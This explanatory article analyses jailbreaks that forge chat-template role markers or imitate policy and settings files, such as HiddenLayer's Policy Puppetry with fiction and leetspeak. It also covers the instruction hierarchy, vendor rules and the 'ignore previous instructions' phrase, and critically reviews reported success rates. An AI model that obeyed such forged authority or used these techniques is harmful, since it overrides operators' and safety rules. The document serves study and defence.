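# Jailbreaks that impersonate system prompts, policies and configuration files

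## How a chat model is told who is speaking

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. ChatGPT runs on such models, as do shopping assistants, coding tools and customer-service bots. The text a chat model receives rarely comes from a single source. The company that built the model supplies some of it, the business that deploys the model supplies more, a customer types a question, and the software may add a web page written by a stranger. These sources do not have equal authority. For example, if a shop forbids discounts, the model should follow that rule even when a customer demands one.

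Some attacks try to get around that ranking by making an ordinary message look like something with more authority, such as the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), a policy document, a settings file, or the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's. If the disguise works, the model treats the attacker's words as the operator's. This is possible because of how software turns a conversation into input for the model.

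### From a list of messages to one stream

Suppose a bakery has an assistant on its website. A customer asks whether the shop will open during Saturday's street fair, and demands half-price croissants in the same message. The bakery's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a label, called its role, that identifies where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

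All five roles appear in the bakery's conversation. The model's provider uses a system message to ask for short replies. The programmer who built the site adds a developer message that bars the assistant from offering discounts. The customer's text is a user message. The assistant then calls a web browser tool to open the fair's page, and the page's text comes back in a tool message. Everything the model writes, including the call to the browser, goes under the assistant role.

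A language model processes a sequence of tokens rather than a list of messages. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each represented by an integer, and a program called a tokenizer converts text into them. When OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside programmers in March 2023, programmers would send messages, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* the input was still "rendered to the model as a sequence of 'tokens'".

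The chat template is a fixed format that turns the list of labeled messages into one stream. It marks where messages begin and end with reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that only the template should insert. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as entries with structural rather than linguistic meaning. Willison (2024) points out in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* that models generally set aside particular integers for them.

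OpenAI's 2023 template was called Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. In that style, the bakery's stream starts with a reserved token that opens a message, followed by the word "system", a line break, the provider's text, and a reserved token that closes the message. The next message has the same wrapping and contains the word "developer" (a role that OpenAI added after ChatML) and the discount rule. The customer's message, the call to the browser and the text of the fair's page follow in the same format. The template then opens one last message with the word "assistant" and leaves it open. The model continues the stream from there, token by token, until it produces a closing token.

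In ChatML, only the opening and closing markers are reserved tokens. The role name between them is an ordinary word that any customer could type. Some other templates give each role its own reserved token, and Harmony, the format OpenAI wrote for its downloadable gpt-oss models, puts another marker between the role name and the text. In all these formats, the markers mean something only because of training. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* says that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the tokens that separate the parts of the prompt, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without Harmony.

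OpenAI described ChatML in a short document in openai-python, its public code repository, which showed the same conversation in two forms. The first was a structured list in which reserved tokens were a different type of item from the text around them. The second ran markers and text together as one string of characters. OpenAI labeled this the "unsafe raw string" format because it "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax". The company compared this to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form, the site pastes it into a command of its own, and the database runs the result. A user who types the characters of a role marker is trying something similar. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) explains that whether this works depends partly on tokenizer settings, some of which turn those characters into ordinary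 text.

Because ChatML made the source of each piece of text explicit, OpenAI saw it as a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". In the same document, OpenAI admitted that it had so far trained its models on only a few system messages and that they paid much more attention to examples in user messages, so the labels were in place before the models had learned to give them much weight. OpenAI later removed the document from the repository. A programmer posting as hanchung.lee noted the removal on the company's forum, and the reply there mentioned no plan to republish it.

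### Who controls each part

A role label records how a piece of text entered the conversation, not necessarily who wrote it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the application always sets the role, and the model never generates it. End users control the words of a user message but not its label. Developers have more control. OpenAI notes that they may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. The user role is also a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply, so a user message may contain no words from an end user. OpenAI adds that in applications built by outside developers, the model cannot know whether a separate end user exists.

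Whoever wrote the fair's web page has no account with the bakery and may not know that the conversation is taking place, but still decides what the tool message contains. The customer may never see that text.

The meaning of "system message" has changed, which can mislead readers of the research. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for text from the application's developer. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, only OpenAI writes system messages, and developers have a separate role. OpenAI would therefore now call a "system prompt" in the older sense a developer message. OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the roles in the August 2026 revision.

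### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The two main names for attacks on chat models are "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, meant to make a model break its safety rules. A prompt injection makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the end user supplies it and indirect when it arrives in third-party material such as a web page. They also observe that injections target the application built on a model rather than the model itself.

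A customer who talks the bakery's assistant into selling half-price croissants has carried out a direct prompt injection, which breaks the bakery's rule but no safety rule. If the fair's page contains a line telling AI assistants to advertise its raffle, and the assistant obeys, the injection is indirect. A customer who coaxes the assistant into abuse that its maker trained it to refuse has jailbroken it, even if the bakery never gave an instruction about abuse. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often conflict with no earlier instruction, because the behavior they attack comes from training.

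Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap because a jailbreak is defined by its goal and an injection by the authority of whoever gives the instruction. A user who writes a fake system message saying that the safety rules are off has the goal of a jailbreak and uses the method of an injection. The overlap also grows when an operator writes its safety policy into the system prompt, since a jailbreak then conflicts with an instruction from a higher-ranked role. For this reason, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) counts jailbreaks among the attacks that a ranking of roles can defend against.

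Researchers score both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The number means little until one knows what counts as an attempt. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, hired 127 people to attack versions of the company's GPT-5-Mini model on tasks such as extracting a secret PIN. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked, and each could earn a share of a bounty for succeeding. Against the unmodified model they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but on only 1.5% of individual attempts, with an average of about 33 attempts per task. Both figures are correct. For an attacker who can retry at no cost, the first is closer to the real risk. (Some of the literature reports the complement and calls it robustness, which here would be 63.8%.)

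### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues traced all these attacks to models' tendency to give text from untrusted users the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with the full privileges of the operating system. Their remedy was the instruction hierarchy, under which instructions from a higher role prevail when there is a conflict. Models have to be trained to follow it.

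Guo and colleagues state the rule precisely, for the order system, developer, user, tool. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses. Let $C_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting down from the top. Then

$$
B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset, \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The procedure starts with every response the model could give and works down the roles. At each role, it discards the responses that break that role's instructions. If that would leave no responses, it ignores those instructions and moves on to the next role.

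Suppose the bakery's assistant has only eight possible replies, all of which answer the question about Saturday. They differ in whether they are short or long, whether they offer the discount, and whether they mention the raffle.

| Role | Instruction | Replies left if applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Keep the reply short | 4 | Applied |
| Developer | Offer no discount | 2 | Applied |
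| User | Sell the croissants at half price | 0 | Ignored, so 2 remain |
| Tool | Mention the raffle | 1 | Applied |

The remaining reply is short, refuses the discount and advertises the raffle. It includes the raffle because, under the formula, the model must follow any instruction that is compatible with those above it, even one from a stranger's web page. That conflicts with OpenAI's own policy. The *Model Spec* gives tool messages no authority by default, so the model should treat the line about the raffle as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow the page. Wallace and colleagues were stricter in their training data, where they assumed that a model should ignore every instruction it finds while browsing.

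The formula also simplifies by treating each role's instructions as a block. Read literally, it would discard the customer's reasonable question along with the impossible demand. Guo and colleagues say the model ignores the conflicting instructions, which is surely what the formula is meant to express. When two instructions of equal authority conflict, they and the *Model Spec* give the later one priority.

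OpenAI also places a "root" level above all the roles. Root rules come only from the *Model Spec* and its detailed policies, and no message can override them, not even a genuine system message that declares a special testing mode. Under these rules, even a perfect imitation of a system prompt should not help an attacker get past the most serious prohibitions. However, OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec.

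Below the root level, an instruction's authority depends on its role label. Suppose the model mistakes the customer's demand for a system instruction. The system instructions now require a short reply and half-price croissants, which leaves two of the eight replies. The developer's ban on discounts would rule out both, so the model ignores it. The raffle line rules out one of the two, and the assistant sends a short message offering croissants at half price. The result is the same if the model makes the smaller mistake of treating the demand as a second developer message, because the demand comes later than the ban and replaces it.

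In both cases the model has applied the rule correctly to the wrong roles. The formula assumes that each instruction arrives with its true position in the ranking. In the stream the model processes, that position is only a role name and a few markers some distance before the instruction. The model has to infer the instruction's role from these and from whatever else the text suggests.

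## Authority given by the channel and authority claimed in the text

The bakery's assistant gets one indication of a passage's authority from the software that delivered it and another from the passage's own text, and the two can conflict.

Assigned authority is the authority a passage gets from the role under which the system delivered it. The bakery's software puts everything the customer types under the user role, so it all has a user's authority, whatever it contains. Claimed authority is the authority a writer asserts through a passage's wording, style or format. A customer who asks for half-price croissants in an ordinary sentence claims only a customer's authority. If the same customer writes the request to look like a numbered rule from the shop's pricing policy, they claim the shop's authority.

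Impersonation is an attack in which text claims more authority than the system assigned to it. If $a(p)$ is the assigned authority of a passage $p$, and $c(p)$ is its claimed authority on the same ranking, then impersonation requires

$$
c(p) > a(p).
$$

Text that claims more authority than its channel gives is not always an attack. A student might paste a system prompt into a chat window to ask what it means. The claim may also be true, as when the bakery's owner types an instruction into the customer chat window and signs it. The software still delivers the instruction as a user message, and the model has no more evidence of who wrote it than if a customer had signed the owner's name.

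Software records the assigned authority, but the claimed authority depends on how a reader would take the passage, so $c(p)$ is less exact than it looks in the formula. A customer's order in capital letters sounds commanding, but the capitals do not suggest that anyone else wrote it. $c(p)$ is most useful when read as the rank of the passage's apparent source, regardless of how forceful the passage sounds.

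### What attackers imitate

The most mechanical form of impersonation is copying role markers. A customer types the characters that close a user message and open a developer message in the bakery's chat template, then adds a line allowing discounts. The software still lists all of this as one user message, so its assigned authority has not changed, but the stream now seems to contain a user message followed by a developer message. If the tokenizer turns the typed characters into reserved tokens, nothing in the stream distinguishes the forged markers from real ones.

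An attacker can also imitate a document instead of the markers. The customer's message might be written as a store policy, or as an XML or JSON settings file in which a field for discounts has the value "allowed". The Policy Puppetry jailbreak uses this technique. The message may never state who wrote it, but the type of document implies that the operator did, since operators write settings files and customers ordinarily do not.

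In the simplest form, which takes no technical knowledge, the customer writes that they are the manager and that half price is fine today. Other unverifiable statements about the speaker do not claim authority. A customer who mentions a nut allergy is stating something that may change the best answer, but is not claiming a right to give orders. People can abuse claims of that kind too. OpenAI does not want its models to tailor political persuasion to an individual, even when a user asks to have their own mind changed, because anyone could then get around the rule by pretending to be the intended target.

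The last form imitates the model's own reasoning. Some models write a hidden chain of thought before they answer, and an attacker can put a passage in that style into a user message, ending with the conclusion that the discount is allowed. This form fits the definition less neatly than the others because OpenAI gives assistant messages no authority to issue instructions, so the passage would gain no rank by passing for the model's own words. It would gain trust, since a model that mistakes the conclusion for its own has little reason to check whether the person who supplied it was entitled to decide the matter. Imitated reasoning therefore counts as impersonation only if "authority" includes this kind of trust as well as the right to command.

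Attackers can combine the forms. A fake settings file might follow a forged marker and name the company as its author.

### Role-play, open defiance and wrong labels

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to pretend to be someone else, such as a baker who never charges full price. The user openly speaks as the user, and so claims no more authority than the channel gives. Role-play mixes with impersonation when a user announces that the assistant is now in a "developer mode" without rules. The announcement is partly role-play and partly a claim that such a mode exists and that someone with the power to turn it on has done so. OpenAI's policy covers both parts. Lower-ranked text should not change how the model interprets higher-ranked rules, whether the text is an order, a moral appeal, a clever argument or an attempt to draw the model into another persona.

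A user who writes "ignore previous instructions" can defy a developer openly, without pretending to be the developer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set the model up as a math tutor that gives hints but no solutions, and a ninth-grader tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. A model could correctly identify the speaker and still fail by letting a user overrule a developer. The same words are legitimate when users want to cancel their own earlier requests.

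Sometimes the software around a model places low-ranked text under a higher role. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this error from text that imitates a higher role. The bakery could make this mistake by copying the fair's web page into its developer message every morning. The line about the raffle would then have a developer's authority. Its claimed authority would not exceed its assigned authority, so an assistant that advertised the raffle would be applying the ranking correctly. The bakery would have to fix its software, because being better at spotting imitations would not help the model.

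A forged marker differs from this, even when it reaches the model as a reserved token, because the message still has the correct label in the bakery's list. The error occurs later, when the list is converted into a stream of tokens.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI last revised its *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganization around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking of instructions, "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category, whereas OpenAI previously listed being misled by a third party as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

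The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the model should find the instructions that apply. The model first collects candidate instructions from the *Model Spec* itself and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes its authority from the section or message that contains it. The model then applies the ranking and also drops any candidate that goes against the evident intent of a higher-ranked instruction or looks like a mistake.

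OpenAI gives quoted text no authority by default, even inside a developer message, and treats tool messages the same way. Quoted text includes anything in quotation marks, YAML, JSON or XML, and anything in a special block for untrusted text. Images and file attachments also have no authority by default. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes nearly the same wording from the first version of the spec, which OpenAI published in 2024.

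Under this rule, a customer's plain request has a user's authority but loses it when written in JSON. Imitating a settings file would therefore weaken an attack on a model that followed OpenAI's policy exactly, so the disguise can help only against a model that has learned to treat such formats as a sign of importance. OpenAI recommends these formats to developers for marking text that the model should not obey.

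Text can also gain authority through delegation. A developer can tell the model, in unquoted text, to follow instructions found in a particular place. Users may also delegate implicitly. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's AGENTS file, which holds notes for such assistants. OpenAI asks the model to consider where the text came from and how much the user probably knows about it. The model should trust an AGENTS file in the current project more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and it should not trust a random web page at all. It should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that may be intended but could do serious damage.

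Under this scheme, a user message that claims to come from OpenAI still has a user's authority at most, so it needs no special treatment.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, takes a looser approach. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators (the developers and businesses that build on Claude), then users, but this order is not strict. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their position in the conversation, not on what kind of person or company they are. Claude should treat instructions inside shared documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, for example, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not simply carry them out.

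Anthropic wants Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company. It also wants Claude to scrutinize requests to unlock behavior more than requests to be more careful.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a passage does not gain authority by claiming it, but OpenAI tries to settle more in advance. It lists file formats and specifies steps, while Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment of who is plausibly speaking. Mowshowitz sees the same contrast in the documents as a whole, with OpenAI favoring rules of action and Anthropic emphasizing character. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* includes the handling of claims of authority among the questions the constitution raises.

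### Hard cases

Suppose the bakery's owner uses a general-purpose chat assistant to edit the settings file for the shop's website. The owner pastes in the YAML file and asks for a later closing time on Saturdays. One line in the file sets the language of replies to French. The file controls the website's software, but not the assistant. Under both companies' rules, the assistant should change the closing time, leave the language setting alone, and keep answering in English. The pasted text appears to have more authority than the system gives it, but nobody is impersonating anyone. A defense that blocked every message resembling a settings file would block this legitimate request.

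The assistant needs more judgment if the file contains a comment asking anyone who edits it to keep the entries in alphabetical order. Strictly speaking, the comment is quoted text without authority, but the owner almost certainly wants the assistant to respect it, much as a programmer expects a coding assistant to respect relevant comments in code. The assistant should not act on a comment asking the editor to email the file to an unfamiliar address.

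OpenAI gives a similar example in which the pasted text has no quotation marks. A user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The message ends with a request, written as a postscript, to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant drafts the summary and asks whether the user really meant the postscript. To do that, the model has to infer where the user's words end and the article begins.

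Some developers can send only user messages. A programmer might build the bakery's assistant with a simple tool that sends one block of text as a user message, starting with the bakery's rules and ending with whatever the customer typed. OpenAI treats developer and user messages as interchangeable unless both are present, so the model should follow the bakery's rules. But the customer's words have the same authority and come later, so OpenAI's rules, read literally, let a customer cancel the ban on discounts without impersonating anyone.

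The programmer can prevent this by putting the customer's words in a JSON field, which removes their authority, and adding an unquoted instruction to answer the question in that field. OpenAI warns that without a boundary like this, it may be extremely difficult for a model to tell the developer's instructions from malicious ones. Beginning the block with "I am the developer" would not help. Although the statement is true, any customer could write it, and under OpenAI's rules it cannot raise the text above the level of a user message.

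A claim of operator authority in a user message is more plausible under Anthropic's rules. Operators usually write in the system prompt, but Anthropic tells Claude that they may also insert text elsewhere in the conversation. Claude therefore has to judge from context how likely it is that part of a user message came from the operator. If it guesses wrong, it may ignore a legitimate operator or give a user the operator's authority.

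A developer can also deliberately give authority to text that users supply. Suppose the bakery's system prompt tells the assistant to follow each customer's saved preferences, which arrive as JSON. Text in that format normally has no authority, but the developer has delegated some to it. In a similar example from OpenAI, the developer of a shop's assistant forbids free shipping, then asks the model to adapt its style to the customer's preferences while ignoring anything that would affect the substance of its replies. The preferences include a thank-you line at the end of every reply and whatever shipping discounts the customer requests. In the correct reply, the assistant refuses free shipping and adds the thank-you line. OpenAI marks the reply as wrong if the assistant refuses free shipping but omits the thank-you line, so a model cannot satisfy the rules by ignoring all quoted text.

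Unlike the developer in OpenAI's example, the bakery did not explicitly limit what it delegated. A customer might list preferences for short answers, no allergen warnings, and a 50% discount. Short answers are plainly a matter of preference, but the discount conflicts with the bakery's own ban and is clearly outside what it had in mind. The allergen warnings are harder to classify, because leaving them out makes replies shorter but may also endanger someone who shares the pastries. OpenAI tells the model to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording. This is reasonable advice, but the model still has to infer what the bakery would want. The October 2026 revision has new guidance on using context and user history. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should adapt to them without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request.

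Anthropic allows operators to expand what users may do, but only up to the operators' own permissions. The same limit follows from OpenAI's ranking, since developers can't override system or root rules and so can't give users the power to do so. Impersonation can still occur within that limit. If a customer adds an entry to the saved preferences that looks like a note from the bakery's management, the customer is claiming more authority than the bakery delegated.

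The last case is a request for more caution that claims too much authority. A customer's message contains an unverified "company notice" telling the assistant not to guess whether a cake is safe for people with allergies, and to refer them to the staff. Although it is presented as the bakery's, the notice has only a user's authority. This usually does not matter, because a user is entitled to ask an assistant not to guess. The model can comply without believing the notice. Anthropic's asymmetry is safe in ordinary cases for the same reason, because Claude gives the notice no extra authority when it does something it would have done for any user.

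The argument fails when the caution harms someone else. If the notice were on the fair's web page, it would have no authority of its own, and an assistant that obeyed it would let a stranger decide which questions the bakery answers. A notice can also sound careful while removing a protection. Suppose it forbids the assistant to tell customers which cakes contain nuts, supposedly for legal reasons, but the bakery has told the assistant to answer such questions. Under OpenAI's ranking, the bakery's real instruction prevails. Some protections do not depend on the operator. Anthropic wants Claude to refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if a genuine operator has told it not to, so a forged notice cannot remove that protection either.

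## Prompts that imitate policy and configuration files

In February 2023, just after Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine, Stanford student Kevin Liu used a prompt injection to extract the chatbot's confidential rules, including its internal codename, Sydney. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, confirmed the rules through the simplest form of impersonation, falsely claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. According to MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack*, Liu's prompt stopped working within a day, but he soon found another that worked.

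The false identity may not have made any difference. Liu already had the rules, and one success does not show whether Bing Chat would have given them to anyone who asked in a similar way. The same doubt applies to Policy Puppetry, a more elaborate attack in which the user imitates a document rather than a person.

### What HiddenLayer reported

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems, published a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry on April 24, 2025, in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025). The attacker writes a user message that resembles a policy file, in a format such as XML, JSON or INI (a simple format for program settings). The attacker can add sections that set the form of the reply or contradict particular rules in the system prompt.

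They demonstrated this on a health care chatbot whose system prompt instructed it to refuse requests for medical advice with a fixed sentence. When given the imitation policy, the chatbot offered a treatment plan. The plan broke the operator's rule, but it is not the sort of answer that developers train models never to give.

McCauley and colleagues added two older techniques to get past trained safety rules. They placed the request inside a fictional scene and obscured its wording with "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. They reported that the resulting template worked on all 21 models they listed, from eight companies, though it needed "minor adjustments" for three of them (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). A version of about 200 tokens kept most of the effect, and another variant extracted system prompts, though not from the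 more advanced reasoning models.

McCauley and colleagues also claimed that the attack needs no particular policy language, as long as the model can interpret the text as policy. They traced the weakness to how models learn from instructions and policy-related data, and concluded it would be hard to patch.

### What a "yes" is worth

HiddenLayer's screenshots show that the attack could work, but its table marks each model "yes" without giving a success rate. Readers cannot tell how many requests the company tried, how often it tried each one, or what it counted as a success.

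As in OpenAI's test with paid attackers, retries can make a weak attack look strong. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts. Even a request with no attack added may succeed eventually. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses to each of a set of unchanged requests and measured a 50% success rate with the stricter of two evaluators.

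The method of judging answers matters as much. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases. When a language model graded the content of the same kind of answers, the figure was 2.7%. Keyword matching would be especially misleading for Policy Puppetry, because the template includes an instruction to avoid the usual wording of a refusal. A model could follow that instruction and still give the attacker nothing useful.

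HiddenLayer also had a commercial interest in the result. Its article concludes that models cannot monitor themselves and recommends additional security tools, including HiddenLayer's own, which it shows detecting the attack. The results may still be correct, and others could check them because HiddenLayer published the template. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack* repeated the claims without a new test.

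Later in 2025, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) independently tested HiddenLayer's template on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, as a baseline for their own attacks in *Strong but Brittle*. On the smaller model, the template succeeded on 1.4% to 6.3% of requests in four of the five test collections and 28.5% in the fifth, HarmBench. The larger model's rate on HarmBench was almost the same. The paper's summary puts the template's success rate below 10%, which does not match its HarmBench result. The same requests almost never succeeded without the template, so it had some effect, but its success rates were far too low for a universal bypass.

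Three other open models did worse. Chen and colleagues scored answers from 0% (a refusal or a harmless answer) to 100% (extremely specific and harmful). Average scores with the template were 16–24% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 22–33% for a small Qwen3 model and 38–41% for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The comparison for these models omits the plain requests, so it does not show how much the template raised each score.

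HiddenLayer did not test any of these five models. It reported a yes for each of the 21 models it did test, and those results could be correct, but a yes could mean a success rate of 5% or 95%. HiddenLayer also did not run the full attack without the policy format, which would have been the simplest way to find out whether the format mattered.

### Four explanations

HiddenLayer says Policy Puppetry works because the model mistakes the text for real policy. If so, the attack works by impersonation, and its success should depend on whose policy the file appears to be. A customer's order form in the same XML format should work no better than an ordinary request.

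This explanation is enough for the health care chatbot. The operator had made the rule against medical advice and could have removed it, so a model that thought the operator wrote the file would have reason to comply. But operators cannot lift the most serious safety rules. A model that broke one of those because of a supposed operator policy would be wrong about both who wrote the file and what operators may permit.

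Some evidence also suggests that a settings format does not by itself make a model more likely to follow a text. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter meant to keep sensitive data from reaching AI coding assistants, in which a language model applies the operator's policy to each prompt. The model did this significantly better when the policy was in plain language than when it was in JSON. Because the policy was genuine and the model was sorting prompts, the result is only indirect evidence about attacks. It is consistent with HiddenLayer's view that any recognizable policy will work, but not with the idea that models generally defer to JSON. Separate research on how writing style affects the role a model perceives gives HiddenLayer's explanation more support.

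A file can also affect the answer without having any authority. If it lists fields to fill in or requires a fixed output format, a refusal does not fit, and the model may complete the form instead. If this explanation is right, the attack should still work after the attacker removes every claim that the text is policy, but it should work less well when the message no longer specifies the reply's format.

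Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025), in *BreakFun*, tested a similar attack that claims no authority. It asks the model to work out what a piece of code would print, and the code contains a schema describing the fields the output must have. On three open models, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on average, but only 35% without the schema. With the same structure but neutral field names, it succeeded 66% of the time. In many of the failures with neutral names, the model filled the fields with harmless content. The structure made the model more likely to answer, and the field names influenced what it wrote.

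*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a recent case that involved no schema. During a security exercise, a customer-support assistant refused every direct question about itself. But when asked for raw JSON instead of prose, it returned retrieved documents, records of its tool calls and the output of its own safety classifier, though never its system prompt.

Another possibility is that safety training contained few requests in this form. A model learns to read XML and JSON from the vast text used in its initial training, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, mostly in ordinary prose. It may then understand a request in an unusual format without recognizing it as one to refuse. Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *StructTransform*, two months before HiddenLayer's article. They rewrote requests as data files, database queries and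 syntaxes that a language model had invented. Success rates with the invented syntaxes reached 97% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These attacks can hardly have relied on an operator's authority, since no operator writes policies in those syntaxes. However, they inferred the gap in safety training from the success of their attacks and did not examine the training data.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas provide further evidence for this explanation. They asked other models to judge whether prompts containing their schema were harmful, and the judges caught more of them after first writing out the readable text without the surrounding code. The judges did not have to fill in the schema, so the pull toward a particular answer format cannot explain why they missed some prompts. The structure must also have made the requests harder to recognize.

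The last explanation is that the fiction or the obscured wording was mainly responsible for the prompts' success. HiddenLayer's account gives this some support. Leetspeak produced more consistent results on advanced models and on the most harmful requests. For models that resisted the standard template, the company changed only the text of the request. Its published examples for o1 and Gemini 2.5 have more story and heavier respelling, and the o1 example also includes assurances that the request is permitted. The policy format alone was clearly not enough on those models. The health care demonstration used neither fiction nor leetspeak, so they are not always necessary, at least against an operator's rule.

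These explanations are compatible, and different ones may hold for different models. The evidence for an effect of structure is currently stronger than the evidence for mistaken authority, because researchers have tested structure without the claim of authority. On the smaller gpt-oss model, the *BreakFun* attack succeeded 96% of the time, while HiddenLayer's template succeeded 6% of the time on requests from the same benchmark. The two teams judged answers differently, and OpenAI could have trained gpt-oss against HiddenLayer's template, which was published before the model's release. Even so, an attack can evidently succeed very often by using structure without posing as policy.

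### A comparison that would separate them

A better test would start with the full attack and change one part at a time. Each explanation predicts that a different change will greatly reduce the attack's success.

| Change to the full attack | Taken for real policy | Shape of the answer | Rare in safety training | Fiction or obscured wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same file, plainly the user's own | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |
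| No prescribed form for the reply | Little change | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Same policy in plain prose | Little change | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| No story, normal spelling | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large fall |

For the bakery's assistant, the first change would turn a fake store policy on discounts into a customer's order form with the same fields and the same request for half-price croissants. The plain-prose version would still claim to be store policy and prescribe the form of the reply. Leetspeak is presumably rare in safety training too, which makes the last row less clear-cut, so the test should remove the story and the respelling separately.

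Testing every combination of the five ingredients (the claim to be policy, the file format, the prescribed reply, the story and the respelling) would be better than changing one at a time, which would miss ingredients that work only together. Each ingredient is either present or absent, so there are $2^5 = 32$ versions. The effect of an ingredient is then the average success rate of the 16 versions with it minus the average of the 16 without it. Comparing smaller groups of versions would show whether, for instance, a claim to be policy helps only in a settings file.

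Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) have already used this kind of calculation on a larger set of techniques in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Testing the 32 versions on 100 requests, with ten attempts at each, would take 32,000 responses per model. The first stage of Timm and colleagues' tests used 60,000, from 1,500 attacks on 40 requests each, so the number of responses is not a serious obstacle.

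The versions should be similar in length, since removing an ingredient normally also shortens the prompt. They should use new wording, because a developer may have trained its models against the published template. The plain requests should get the same number of attempts, and people should check a sample of the automated judgments.

The researchers could also test the authority explanation directly by delivering the same file in a genuine developer message. If the model refused to break a safety rule for the developer but broke it for the user, then mistaking the user's file for a developer's could not explain the jailbreak. If the file worked equally well in either role, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have mistaken the source or ignored it.

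### Results on models from 2026

No one appears to have published a test of HiddenLayer's original template on the leading commercial models of 2026. Such a test might reveal little about how the technique works. Timm and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to do poorly because developers patch against them. They therefore wrote new versions of 67 known techniques, including policy impersonation, appeals to false authority and requests in structured data, and combined them.

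In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas of serious misuse. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the attacker's were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 were. They found none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The automated evaluators missed about a quarter of the successes that human reviewers identified, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher.

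*AI Security Leaderboard* reports the effect of individual techniques, but the public version withholds their names, so readers cannot tell whether policy impersonation was among those that helped.

A second set of results has the same limitation. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of a different composite attack on 23 models. The attack combined a claim of authority, fiction, a persona and a schema, and the post groups Policy Puppetry with schema attacks. It succeeded on all 179 test requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is also on HiddenLayer's list, but on none against three newer Claude models. According to the post, this was probably due to a combination of better training and separate filters, but the test cannot separate their effects.

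Letting a model reason before answering often lowered the attack success rate. The rate fell from 99% to 24% on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 but rose from 92% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

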